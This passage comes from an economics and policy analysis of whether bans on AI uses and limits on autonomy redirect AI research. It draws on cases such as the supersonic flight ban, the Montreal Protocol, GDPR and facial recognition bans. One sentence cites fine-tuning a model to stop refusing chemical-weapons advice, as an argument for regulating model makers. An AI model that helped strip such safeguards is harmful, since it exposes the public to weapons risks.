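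Rules on both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

The companies would not reach this outcome on their own. If the generalist went to 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would add only its usual 0.25 and stop at 0.75. The generalist would then make 0.125, less than it started with. It invests more only if it can be sure that the specialist will too, and the pair of rules ensures that.

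In the full game, a higher safety requirement leads to more safety and better performance if safety work makes performance cheaper to improve, but it can reduce performance if safety work makes those improvements more expensive.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs have this general shape and the companies would put some effort into both safety and performance even without regulation. But the range of rules that backfire can be narrow, and safety fell only modestly in their simulations with renegotiated shares. They present the game as a demonstration of what can happen and do not measure real companies or laws.

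Laufer and colleagues assume that the specialist's safety work can fully replace the generalist's, but according to the Fast Company article, an application company cannot easily find flaws inherited from the base model. If a rule tested for those flaws, the specialist would need the generalist's help to pass, and the generalist would have less room to cut back on its own safety work. The main results also assume only one generalist and one specialist. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between model makers could reduce the problem, because specialists would prefer a model that needed less extra safety work.

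With a single specialist, the rule covers the generalist's entire market, unlike the case at the start of this section. If the same formulas apply to 20 identical sectors and the rule covers only one, the generalist cuts its safety work by at most 5%, because the other 19 sectors still pay for it. Those 19 sectors also get a slightly less safe model, even though the rule doesn't cover them. Regulation would backfire as much as in the simple game only if weak rules covered much of the market.

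Another reason to regulate both companies is that an application company can undo a model maker's precautions. Williams and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning a model so that it no longer refuses to give advice on chemical weapons. They expect regulators will need to require model makers to guard against such changes, perhaps by limiting how customers can modify a model. They would add duties for application companies only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, because there are so many of them and compliance is hardest for small firms.

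### Rules that cover more of the market

The low estimate of 4.5% assumes the ban covers only a twentieth of the developer's revenue. A government could affect a larger share by banning AI in many sectors at once, or by restricting something that customers in most sectors want, such as a model's ability to act without supervision. The table uses the same formula, with q at 0.9 and illustrative shares of revenue.

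| What the rule covers | s | Fall in effort if e = 1 | Fall in effort if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sector worth 5% of revenue | 0.05 | 4.5% | 1% |
| Ten such sectors | 0.5 | 45% | 14% |
| Unsupervised action, worth 60% of revenue | 0.6 | 54% | 18% |
| The same, but supervised products win back half of the lost revenue | 0.3 | 27% | 8% |

Ten sector bans would have a large effect, but mostly on the total amount of research, because they would make all the skills those sectors share with the rest of the economy less profitable. A limit on unsupervised action lowers the return on one capability in every sector, while leaving the return on supervised assistance unchanged or even raising it. Such a limit is therefore more likely to change the direction of research, and it could affect how the shared model is trained as well as the products built on it.

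The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because many customers would rather have a supervised product than none. Supervised and unsupervised products also need many of the same skills. Mehta and colleagues' model learned to meet every part of a request, test its work properly and avoid breaking what already worked. A customer who approves each step would also pay for those improvements, so developers would have reason to keep making them even under a strict limit on autonomy.

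## What bans on use did to other technologies

Governments restricted the use of other technologies long before AI, and often left research on them legal. Three examples are the US ban on supersonic flight over land, the treaty on blinding lasers and the agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By contrast, US policy on embryonic stem cells withheld research money but did not restrict use.

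### Supersonic airliners

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom. Since 27 April 1973, US rules have barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound (Mach 1) over the country without special authorisation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to stop the booms. But according to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and nobody could reliably monitor or control one. The FAA restricted speed instead, which was much easier to enforce.

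The ban still allowed companies to design and build supersonic aircraft, test them in controlled areas with the FAA's permission, and fly passengers at supersonic speed over the ocean. From 1978, flights to and from US airports also had to keep sonic booms made outside the country from reaching US shores.

Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and never had a successor, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land may not explain this, because Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban began. The FAA's *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight* attributes that decision to high costs and slow development.

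The prospect of a ban may still have contributed. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to 1,253 sonic booms over six months, and many residents objected. Congress told the FAA in 1968 to set standards for sonic booms, and according to NASA, the FAA formally proposed a speed limit within a couple of years. Anyone deciding in 1971 whether to keep paying for Boeing's airliner would have known that it might not be allowed to fly at full speed over the United States.

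It is also hard to say whether Concorde would have had a successor if overland routes had been open. NASA lists economic and environmental problems first among the reasons for Concorde's end, and also lists a fatal crash in 2000. It adds that bans on supersonic flight over land in the US and elsewhere greatly limited the aircraft's revenue. Ocean routes stayed open throughout, but nobody built a second airliner to serve them, so those routes alone were probably not worth the cost of a new aircraft.

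Noise at take-off and landing was another regulatory obstacle, separate from sonic booms. The FAA announced in 1978 that it would not certify a new supersonic aircraft that was noisier at take-off and landing than subsonic aircraft were allowed to be. It proposed specific limits in 1990, withdrew them in 1994 and proposed new ones in 2020, which it has not made final. A manufacturer starting work in the 1990s would not have known exactly what noise standard its engines had to meet. The FAA still does not expect anyone to apply for certification until it settles the limits.

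Research on quieter supersonic flight began before the ban. According to NASA, engineers in the 1960s were considering how an aircraft's shape might soften its sonic boom, and the plan for a US supersonic airliner made this a top priority. NASA kept working on the problem over the next half-century.

The result is the X-59, an experimental aircraft whose shape is meant to stop its shock waves from merging into a loud boom. People on the ground should hear a sound more like a car door closing. The X-59 first broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude NASA plans to use when it flies the aircraft over towns and surveys residents (NASA, 2026).

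Boom Supersonic, a private manufacturer, has a different method, which it calls "boomless cruise". In early 2025 its experimental XB-1 jet flew supersonic while the atmosphere bent the boom back upwards before it reached the ground. This depends on the weather as well as on speed and altitude, so an airline would have to adjust the speed along the route. Boom flew the test under a special authorisation, which the ban allows.

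In July 2026 the FAA proposed to replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure of the sonic boom at the ground. It chose this figure because measurements suggested that any boom at that level is either a low rumble, similar to background street noise, or too faint to hear. *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a performance-based rule, meaning that it specifies a result and lets operators propose how to achieve it.

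The noise limit in the FAA's new rule still favours boomless cruise, which can meet it. A low-boom aircraft like the X-59 could not use the rule if its thump exceeded the limit, and the FAA wants more research before it allows such flights. The international body that sets aviation standards does not expect to finish a low-boom standard until about 2031, according to Scata (2025), in *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. The FAA aims to finalise its own rules by mid-2027.

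The ban very probably made supersonic airliners less profitable, but it is only one of several plausible reasons why companies stopped developing them. No comparable technology escaped the ban to show what would have happened without it. The evidence about quiet designs is also mixed, since research on them began before the ban and a public agency did much of it. For 50 years, a very quiet supersonic aircraft would have faced the same speed limit over land as a loud one.

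### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. The work was controversial because the cells come from embryos.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines (populations of cells that a laboratory keeps growing) that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money, but those who also took federal grants for the approved lines had to run two physically and organisationally separate laboratories. The approved lines were of little use for developing treatments because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

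*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect by comparing this field with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. US scientists had pioneered both in 1998, biologists considered them similarly important, and the government placed no new limits on RNA interference.

The researchers took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and about 50 on RNA interference, and counted how many papers by US authors and how many by foreign authors cited them each year. A general decline in US science would have reduced US citations in both fields. If US authors fell behind only in stem cells, the funding policy was the likely cause.

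Scientists who lost funding for research on human embryonic stem cells might have switched to adult or animal stem cells, so Furman and colleagues decided against using research on those cells as their main comparison.

US research on human embryonic stem cells fell to about 35–40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003. Clancy notes that US citations may have returned to their earlier level by 2004, although the government had not relaxed the policy.

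Scientists at the top 25 US universities recovered almost completely, and papers with foreign co-authors suffered less than purely American ones. Elite universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, sought donors interested in particular diseases such as diabetes. Private funding for the field seems to have roughly matched public funding in the years after the decision. State programmes can't explain the early recovery, because the first state to award research grants, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

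This is fairly good evidence that the policy caused a temporary fall, though the fall was relative to what scientists had expected. The previous administration had invited applications for federal grants in this field but never awarded any, so US scientists mostly lost money they had hoped to receive. Uncertainty around the 2000 election may also have contributed. Because Furman and colleagues tracked citations to early papers, they would have missed research that took a completely new approach.

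Research might not recover from a ban on use as it did from the funding policy. That policy made research harder to fund but didn't reduce the potential rewards, so private donors and companies still had good reason to support it. If the government had banned treatments made from the cells, companies at least would have had much less reason to fund the research.

Clancy describes a milder restriction on research, the stricter safety rules imposed on University of California laboratories after a fatal laboratory accident at the Los Angeles campus in 2008. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023) studied 592 of these laboratories. After the change, those that used dangerous compounds most often published about 1.2 fewer articles a year on them than other laboratories that handled chemicals. Their total output did not detectably fall. They seem to have moved to safer chemicals, which the rules made relatively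 easy to use.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, countries meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons as part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Members of the protocol may not use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses.

The protocol does not forbid members from researching, building or stockpiling these weapons. It also allows lasers that blind someone incidentally, for instance while disabling an enemy's optical equipment. It defines "permanent blindness" as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that leaves a person's eyesight worse than 20/200, measured using both eyes.

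The US Army had been developing the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device for finding and jamming optical sights. The device could also injure the eyes of someone looking through a sight. In September 1995 the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled the system. China was marketing a portable blinding laser, the ZM-87, that year and reportedly stopped producing it around 2000.

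The protocol did not enter into force until 1998, so the Pentagon had no legal duty to cancel its system. The negotiations and the public campaign by the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch are more likely causes. The Army may also have valued the weapon too little to defend it.

Armed forces have continued to use dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's vision. From 2006, US troops in Iraq used green lasers to warn drivers approaching checkpoints. The idea predates the protocol, as US marines had taken a dazzler called the Saber 203 to Somalia in early 1995. But once the protocol applied, a laser weapon designed to be aimed at people's eyes could lawfully have only a temporary effect.

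The evidence about research is much weaker for blinding lasers than for stem cells, because military budgets are partly secret and there is no similar weapon to compare them with. Blinding lasers also share a lot of technology with dazzlers. A dazzler can damage eyes if it is too powerful or too close, so engineers who know how to make a safe one probably know a good deal about making lasers that injure people.

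### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, foams, aerosol sprays and cleaning solvents. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, high-income countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 and 1992, they extended this to a complete phase-out. The agreement also restricted trade with countries that did not join, which made it harder for manufacturers to escape the limits by moving.

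Research remained legal. So did recycling and, within the shrinking limits, continued use. Poorer countries did not face limits at first.

In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) studied whether the Montreal Protocol led to more research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Dugoua counted the US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of the 14 chemicals experts considered the best candidates. The study compared these with 28 hazardous air pollutants, a class of chemicals that includes benzene and formaldehyde and has many similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone.

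Before 1987, a typical substitute appeared in about five patents a year. Afterwards, it appeared in about 21 more each year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. Mentions in scientific articles increased by more than 500%. The rise became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

These figures probably overstate the change, because about 40% of the patents named more than one chemical and were counted once for each. In a second method, Dugoua treated the 14 substitutes as a single group and compared it with a weighted mix of other chemicals. By this method, patents rose by about 135% and articles by about 180%.

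Dugoua found that patents on the substitutes increased gradually for years after countries signed the agreement. Some people have argued that companies already had the substitutes and were waiting for an agreement before revealing them, but then patents should have spiked as soon as countries signed, and the monthly figures show no such spike. The basic molecules had been known on paper for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, find cheap ways to make them and adapt equipment to use them.

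Patents also rose sharply for almost all of the six substitutes that consumers would rarely encounter, such as chemicals for industrial chillers and precision cleaning. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that consumers drove the change, especially after scientists showed in 1988 that CFCs had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

Events before 1987 also suggest that regulation mattered. Some manufacturers began to look for substitutes in the late 1970s, then stopped around 1981. They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign that governments would restrict CFCs further. In the earlier formula, q had fallen close to zero.

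DuPont made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States. CFCs brought in only 2.2% of its revenue in 1986, but it still became one of the two most active companies in patenting substitutes. A small share of a company's revenue can therefore matter a lot if a separate research programme depends on it, but most research on a general-purpose AI model serves many products at once.

Newcomers responded too. Of the 566 companies that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had not done so before, and they produced 43% of the patents. The stem-cell policy and wartime secrecy instead left the strongest institutions with a larger share of the research.

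Of the four cases, this one provides the best evidence that a restriction redirected research. But Dugoua's estimate combines the effect of the 1987 agreement with the effects of later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. Dugoua also chose the comparison chemicals partly because their patents had followed a similar trend before 1987, so the match in those years is weaker evidence than it seems that the comparison is sound.

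The study shows that research on substitutes grew, but it does not show that research on CFCs shrank. Companies had less reason to invent new uses for CFCs, but more reason to invent ways of recycling them or using less of them. Dugoua considers the net effect on CFC research uncertain.

### Could a redesigned product comply?

The cases differ in whether a company could change its product and keep its customers. The table also includes an earlier US ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays, which took effect in 1978.

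| Restriction | What could comply | What happened to research |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight over the US, 1973 | No supersonic airliner, however quiet | NASA continued work on quiet designs, and nobody built a successor to Concorde |
| CFCs in US aerosols, 1978 | Pump sprays and roll-ons, which already existed | Little or no increase in patents on the 14 substitutes |
| CFCs in general, 1987 | Products using new chemicals, after years of development | Patents on substitutes more than doubled |
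| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers with a temporary effect | Armed forces kept using dazzlers, but the effect on research is unclear |
| Federal money for stem cells, 2001 | Work on old cell lines, or on new ones with other money | US research fell for about three years and then recovered |

The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol are the most useful comparison, because both restricted CFCs and involved many of the same companies. Companies could easily meet the aerosol ban with existing products, so they had little to invent. The Montreal Protocol also covered refrigeration and air conditioning, where a full phase-out required new chemicals. Companies could expect a large market for anything that worked, since their competitors would have to give up CFCs too.

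A target therefore seems most likely to steer research when companies can reach it but have not yet done so. The supersonic ban set no such target. The FAA said in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonic without a boom reaching the ground, and it kept a way for companies to test them. But it did not say how quiet an aircraft had to be to carry passengers, so a company would have had to finance the research and then persuade the FAA to change the rule.

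Regulators may not know enough to set a good target. The FAA still lacks the data to say how much sonic boom people will tolerate, so its 2026 proposal uses a level at which the boom has more or less disappeared. If it had waited for that data before acting in 1973, people might have had to live with the noise.

AI rules differ in the same way. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images lets companies keep selling image generators that have adequate safeguards, which gives developers a reason to improve those safeguards. The ban on reading workers' emotions is more like the 1973 speed limit. Outside the medical and safety exceptions, even a more accurate or less intrusive product would be illegal, so companies have more reason to leave the field than to redesign the product.

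A target can also change products without removing the capability behind them, as laser dazzlers show. Replacing CFCs was different because the harm came from the chemicals themselves, so a refrigerator without them could not damage the ozone layer in the same way. A safeguard on an AI model is usually more like the laser case, because someone may be able to remove the safeguard.

### Why the famous examples may mislead

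Political opposition affects which technologies governments restrict. Clancy points out that restrictions on innovation greatly harm a small number of companies or researchers, who then have a strong reason to organise against them, while the benefits are spread so widely that few people gain enough to campaign for them. The restrictions that would slow research most are therefore the least likely to become law, or to last.

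The US banned CFCs in aerosols, where cheap alternatives existed, but industry blocked the Environmental Protection Agency's 1980 proposal to freeze other uses, where alternatives were expensive. Similarly, the government did not tighten its stem-cell policy after scientists found ways around it, and makers of medical implants won legal protection for their suppliers when lawsuits threatened their supply of materials.

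This kind of selection can make bans look more effective than they are. Suppose governments consider banning 100 technologies, of which 50 are commercially promising and 50 are weak. Industry defeats 80% of the bans on promising technologies but only 20% of those on weak ones, so 10 promising and 40 weak technologies are banned. If companies would have abandoned 90% of the weak ones anyway, 36 of the 50 banned technologies disappear even if the bans have no effect, and a historian might conclude from this that bans usually work.

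The numbers are invented, but supersonic airliners could easily be one of the 36, since Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's. Blinding lasers might be another, if armies had better ways to achieve the same result.

Lists of famous cases also tend to miss successful restraint, because a technology that never got beyond an early idea leaves few traces. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that societies have held back from technologies more often than people assume. But it is hard to tell whether people deliberately held back from a technology or saw no use for it.

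AI Impacts, a research group, tried to address this difficulty in its project on "resisted technological temptations". It looked for technologies, such as geoengineering, that people did not pursue despite large apparent gains. That criterion helps to exclude technologies that would have failed anyway. But it requires estimating the value of a product that nobody has built, and early estimates can be far too optimistic, as they were for supersonic airliners.

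The stem-cell policy is probably the least affected of the four cases by the problem of weak technologies. Scientists were enthusiastic about the field, the policy surprised them, and similar research continued abroad. But the policy was a compromise that did not restrict private funding, so we can learn little from it about what a stricter rule would have done. The Montreal Protocol imposed a strict rule on a profitable product, but it gave companies a replacement to sell.

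General-purpose AI looks more like the promising technologies in the example than the weak ones. It already has many paying customers, and its developers have the money and motive to oppose rules that would cost them a lot. A ban on one unpopular use costs them little, so it may pass without much resistance but is also unlikely to change much of their research.

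## What bans on particular AI uses have done so far

City bans on police facial recognition are a good example of a rule that places little burden on developers. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police from using the technology. Network Law Review attributes the ban to privacy concerns. Oakland, California, and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed similar bans that summer.

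In June 2020, during protests against police violence, three large companies restricted facial recognition more than the law required. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

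The best public record of what facial recognition can do comes from the US standards institute, NIST, which tests algorithms that developers submit. In its main test, an algorithm must find a person in a large database that holds a different photograph of them. The best error rate fell from 4% in late 2013 to 0.2% in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks*. By then 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2013. Most of them had started using deep neural networks, which learn which features of an image to use.

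Facial recognition kept improving after the bans, though error rates were already so low that there was little left to gain. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in February 2023 the French company Idemia made the correct match 99.88% of the time in a database of 12 million mugshots. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC. These tests used different photographs and settings, so the small difference between their results means little. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), Idemia said that its errors on visa photographs had fallen by over 40% since its 2025 entry.

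The number of developers grew too. NIST's 2018 evaluation covered 127 algorithms from 45 developers, which Machine Design's *Facial Recognition Software Improves by a Factor of 20 Since 2014* (2018) calls the bulk of the industry. By February 2023 NIST had evaluated more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers, though these may be running totals.

So there is no sign that the industry gave up, but it would be surprising if it had. If the police forces covered by city bans would have supplied 1% of a company's revenue, the earlier formula predicts that research falls by at most 1% when the elasticity is 1. Several leading developers are also French, Japanese or Chinese, and may have gained when the American companies withdrew.

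NIST's best-known scores also cover only part of what the bans restrict. They come largely from mugshots, visa photographs and border checks. City bans stop the police from searching mugshot databases and from identifying people in the street, which is harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in good conditions, but says that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, when the image comes from a surveillance camera. If the bans had slowed work on identifying people in the street, these scores could easily have failed to show it. Counts of patents or research papers would have the same weakness unless they separated street surveillance from unlocking phones.

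The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which took effect in February 2025, more directly targets that capability. But it allows exceptions, doesn't apply to customers outside the EU, and is less than two years old, so any effect on research would still be hard to detect.

### What Chinese police contracts did to commercial software

China provides evidence from the opposite case, because its police forces became major customers for facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied how police contracts affected what companies built next. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies working on facial recognition, of which 1,095 had won at least one public security contract.

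A police contract can give a company access to huge amounts of surveillance video. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Beraja and colleagues called a contract "data-rich" if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median when the police awarded it. They compared companies before and after their first contract, and compared companies that had data-rich contracts with those that had data-scarce ones.

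Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about two more new commercial software products than a data-scarce one. Companies with data-rich contracts also produced more government software, so the commercial products did not replace it. David Yang, one of the researchers, suggests in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that companies don't have to choose between the two markets because "the same algorithm can be applied in multiple places". For example, an algorithm that tracks faces across street cameras can also track shoppers in a store.

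The comparison is fairly convincing because the two groups released software at similar rates before their contracts, and the researchers found little support for other explanations, such as better access to capital or political connections. Their measure is rougher because they counted software registrations, and the program that sorted products by intended customer had a median accuracy of 72%.

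The study is only indirect evidence that government demand steered the technology. Both groups had the police as a customer, and the difference between them was the data. The result therefore does not show how much less a company would have built if the police had bought nothing.

It does point to an effect of use bans that the formula for research effort leaves out. When a ban removes a customer, the developer may lose that customer's data as well as its money. This matters most where nobody else has similar data, as with street surveillance video. But if algorithms developed for police work can be used in shops, the reverse is presumably true, so a company that loses its police contracts can keep improving much of the same technology.

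### Emotion recognition

The EU's ban on AI that infers the emotions of workers or students took effect in February 2025. It covers selling a system for that purpose as well as using one. EU lawmakers justified the ban partly by doubts about whether such systems work, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

A ban on one use can leave the markets for similar uses open. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The ban also covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, not from the content of written text. A developer could therefore lose one set of contracts and still have good reason to improve almost the same software.

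The best-known withdrawals came before the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, saying the analysis added little to what it could learn from their words. In June 2022 Microsoft began removing emotion inference from its general face-analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. The draft AI Act did not yet contain the ban, so the ban cannot explain either decision, though public criticism may have influenced both.

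Microsoft's decision also limited the use of the capability without removing it. The company said it would still use such features in controlled ways to help people with disabilities, for example in Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

General-purpose models make the ban even less likely to affect which capabilities get built. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, the model described a presenter's mood from a picture of his face. An employer who used such a model to judge workers' moods from video would break EU law, but the developer would still want the model to understand faces and voices for other users. The staged demonstration doesn't establish how accurate such judgements are, and because it took place before the ban, it can't show whether the ban has slowed progress.

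California may adopt a similar rule. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill that would stop employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer emotions or collect neural data, except to ensure safety. The legislature had passed the bill by mid-September 2026, but the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it.

### Data-protection law: fewer products or different ones?

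Researchers have much better data on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR forbids hardly any use of data outright, but companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data, and must specify the purpose in advance. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike a use ban, the GDPR mainly makes personal data harder to obtain for AI, and it applies both during and after training. Its effects are therefore better evidence of whether developers adapt to legal pressure than of what happens when they lose a market.

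The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control group and probably overstates how many apps left.

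In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the evidence, Martin and von Grafenstein find this objection persuasive. Google was removing low-quality apps at around the same time, apps did not leave Apple's store on a comparable scale, and Europe accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue. The apps may still have changed in the way the law intended. According to NBER's summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the same study found that apps became less intrusive as well as fewer.

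A second large estimate comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which found that EU companies cut cloud data storage by 26% and processing by 15% relative to similar US companies. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that European demand for cloud services was still growing quickly, but more slowly than in the United States, where AI investment had risen sharply. The gap was also largest in manufacturing, where one would not expect a privacy law to have its greatest effect.

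*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) compared US patents from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. After the EU announced its plans for the GDPR, the affected countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than the comparison with other countries would predict. But the study dates the announcement to 2011, seven years before the law applied, so anything else that held back European technology in those years, such as the eurozone debt crisis, could have contributed to the shortfall. The study also reports a gap when it uses 2016 or 2018 as the starting point.

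None of these studies shows whether developers changed direction. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) examines that question directly, using patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. It separates AI methods that need a lot of data, such as deep learning, from methods that need less, such as rule-based systems and training on synthetic data (artificial data that stands in for real records).

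Companies with more exposure to EU markets shifted towards methods that need less data. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, data-saving patents rose by 1.6% and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5%. Total AI patenting by EU companies fell by 1.1%.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that regulation changed the direction of AI research, but the change was tiny. Over the same decade, the field as a whole moved strongly the other way, towards data-intensive methods. Most of the response came from EU-based companies, and established companies became more dominant, much as the earlier evidence on drugs and patent secrecy would suggest.

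In *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023) compared German companies whose managers said data protection affected their innovation with similar companies whose managers said it did not. Up to 2020, the GDPR had no significant effect on total innovation output, but the share of sales from improved or imitated products rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from products new to the market fell by 0.9 points.

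Blind and colleagues suggest that the law made companies reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but left fewer resources for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein offer another explanation, which is that companies may have altered products just to comply with the law and then reported the altered versions as innovations.

The GDPR created a market for software to record consent, track data and answer customers' requests. Several start-ups that supplied it reached valuations above $1 billion, and American companies came to dominate the market. Apart from synthetic data, techniques for analysing data while keeping it private have had less commercial success. The chemicals that replaced CFCs were also inventions that helped customers comply, but they did the same job as CFCs, while consent software can't do the job of a model that needs a lot of data.

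The law also affected the money available for research. Martin and von Grafenstein report estimates that monthly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 22–25% relative to the United States and earlier trends, largely because American investors pulled back. Younger companies and those that relied heavily on data were affected most. Martin and von Grafenstein judge the overall effect on European innovation to be negative, but most of the measured effects are small and the data mostly end around 2021.

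### What managers said they would do

Before governments had passed many AI laws, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tried to predict how firms would respond to them. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* reports their online experiment with more than a thousand US managers. Some managers read about a proposed general AI law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Others read about an industry regulator's plans, existing law such as negligence and civil rights law, or California's new privacy law. A control group read about none of these.

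Managers who read about the general law were willing to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. They also moved about three percentage points of their AI budget into developing a strategy, mostly from staff training and AI software purchases. Rules from a single industry's regulator affected adoption less than the general law did. Companies with revenue below $10 million reacted more strongly than larger ones.

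The effect on innovation depended on the industry. Reading about regulation made healthcare managers more likely to say they would file patents, and retail managers less likely. Lee and colleagues think this is because patents matter much more in healthcare than in retail.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It recorded people's intentions minutes after they read a short text, and most of its questions were about using AI, not building it. None of the texts described an outright ban. The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on managers' ethical views and their plans to adopt AI.

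Later surveys have also mostly covered opinions or adoption. Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey* reports both concern and support among 885 US executives and middle managers. German surveys are more useful because they cover a law companies already have to follow. In 2024, 52% of companies surveyed by the industry association Bitkom said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. The research institute ZEW put the figure at 24% for companies in the information economy, up from 13% in 2020. The gap between the surveys is a reason not to rely on either figure, but both rose as more companies tried to use AI.

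### Therapy, schools and sexual images

Illinois passed a law restricting AI therapy in 2025, and California's legislature passed a bill with the same name in 2026. According to Tobey and colleagues, the California bill would forbid anyone to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot or to claim that a chatbot is a therapist. Licensed professionals could still use AI to help with therapeutic decisions or to detect mental states if they reviewed and approved the results.

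That exception preserves a market for much of the underlying capability. The ability to respond attentively and detect signs of distress is also valuable to companies that don't call their chatbots therapists. After Illinois passed its law, the makers of Ash, a therapy chatbot, stopped offering it in the state but continued elsewhere, which gives no reason to think they changed what they were building.

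In September 2026 New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). These are the two largest school districts in the United States, so a company that sells only classroom tutors could lose important customers. The developer of a general-purpose model would lose much less, because explaining things clearly is useful to almost everyone. Three months is also too short for a change in research to show up in finished products. The first sign would probably be a fall in hiring or investment at education companies.

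The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images is only a few days old. It could affect development sooner than the therapy and school rules, because developers may have to change how they train general image models to keep them on sale. The ban also removes the lawful European market for apps designed only to undress people in photographs. It is too early to tell whether new image models will be worse at making such images or will only have better filters.

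## Limits on how much AI may do without a human

Unlike a use ban, an autonomy limit lets customers keep using a product if a human takes part. The developer can still sell it, but the customer saves less labour.

Limits on autonomy take two main forms. An approval rule requires a human to confirm each decision before it takes effect. An intervention rule lets the system act by itself while a human stands ready to stop it or take over.

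Requiring a human to approve an AI's work makes the AI's speed less valuable and easy checking more valuable. Suppose an AI agent takes 6 minutes to assess an insurance claim and a clerk takes 10 minutes to check the result, for a total of 16 minutes. Doubling the agent's speed saves 3 minutes, or 19%, whereas without the approval rule it would halve the total. Halving the clerk's checking time saves 5 minutes, or 31%. A developer might therefore make results easier to check, for example by having the agent show the source of each figure and mark the doubtful ones.

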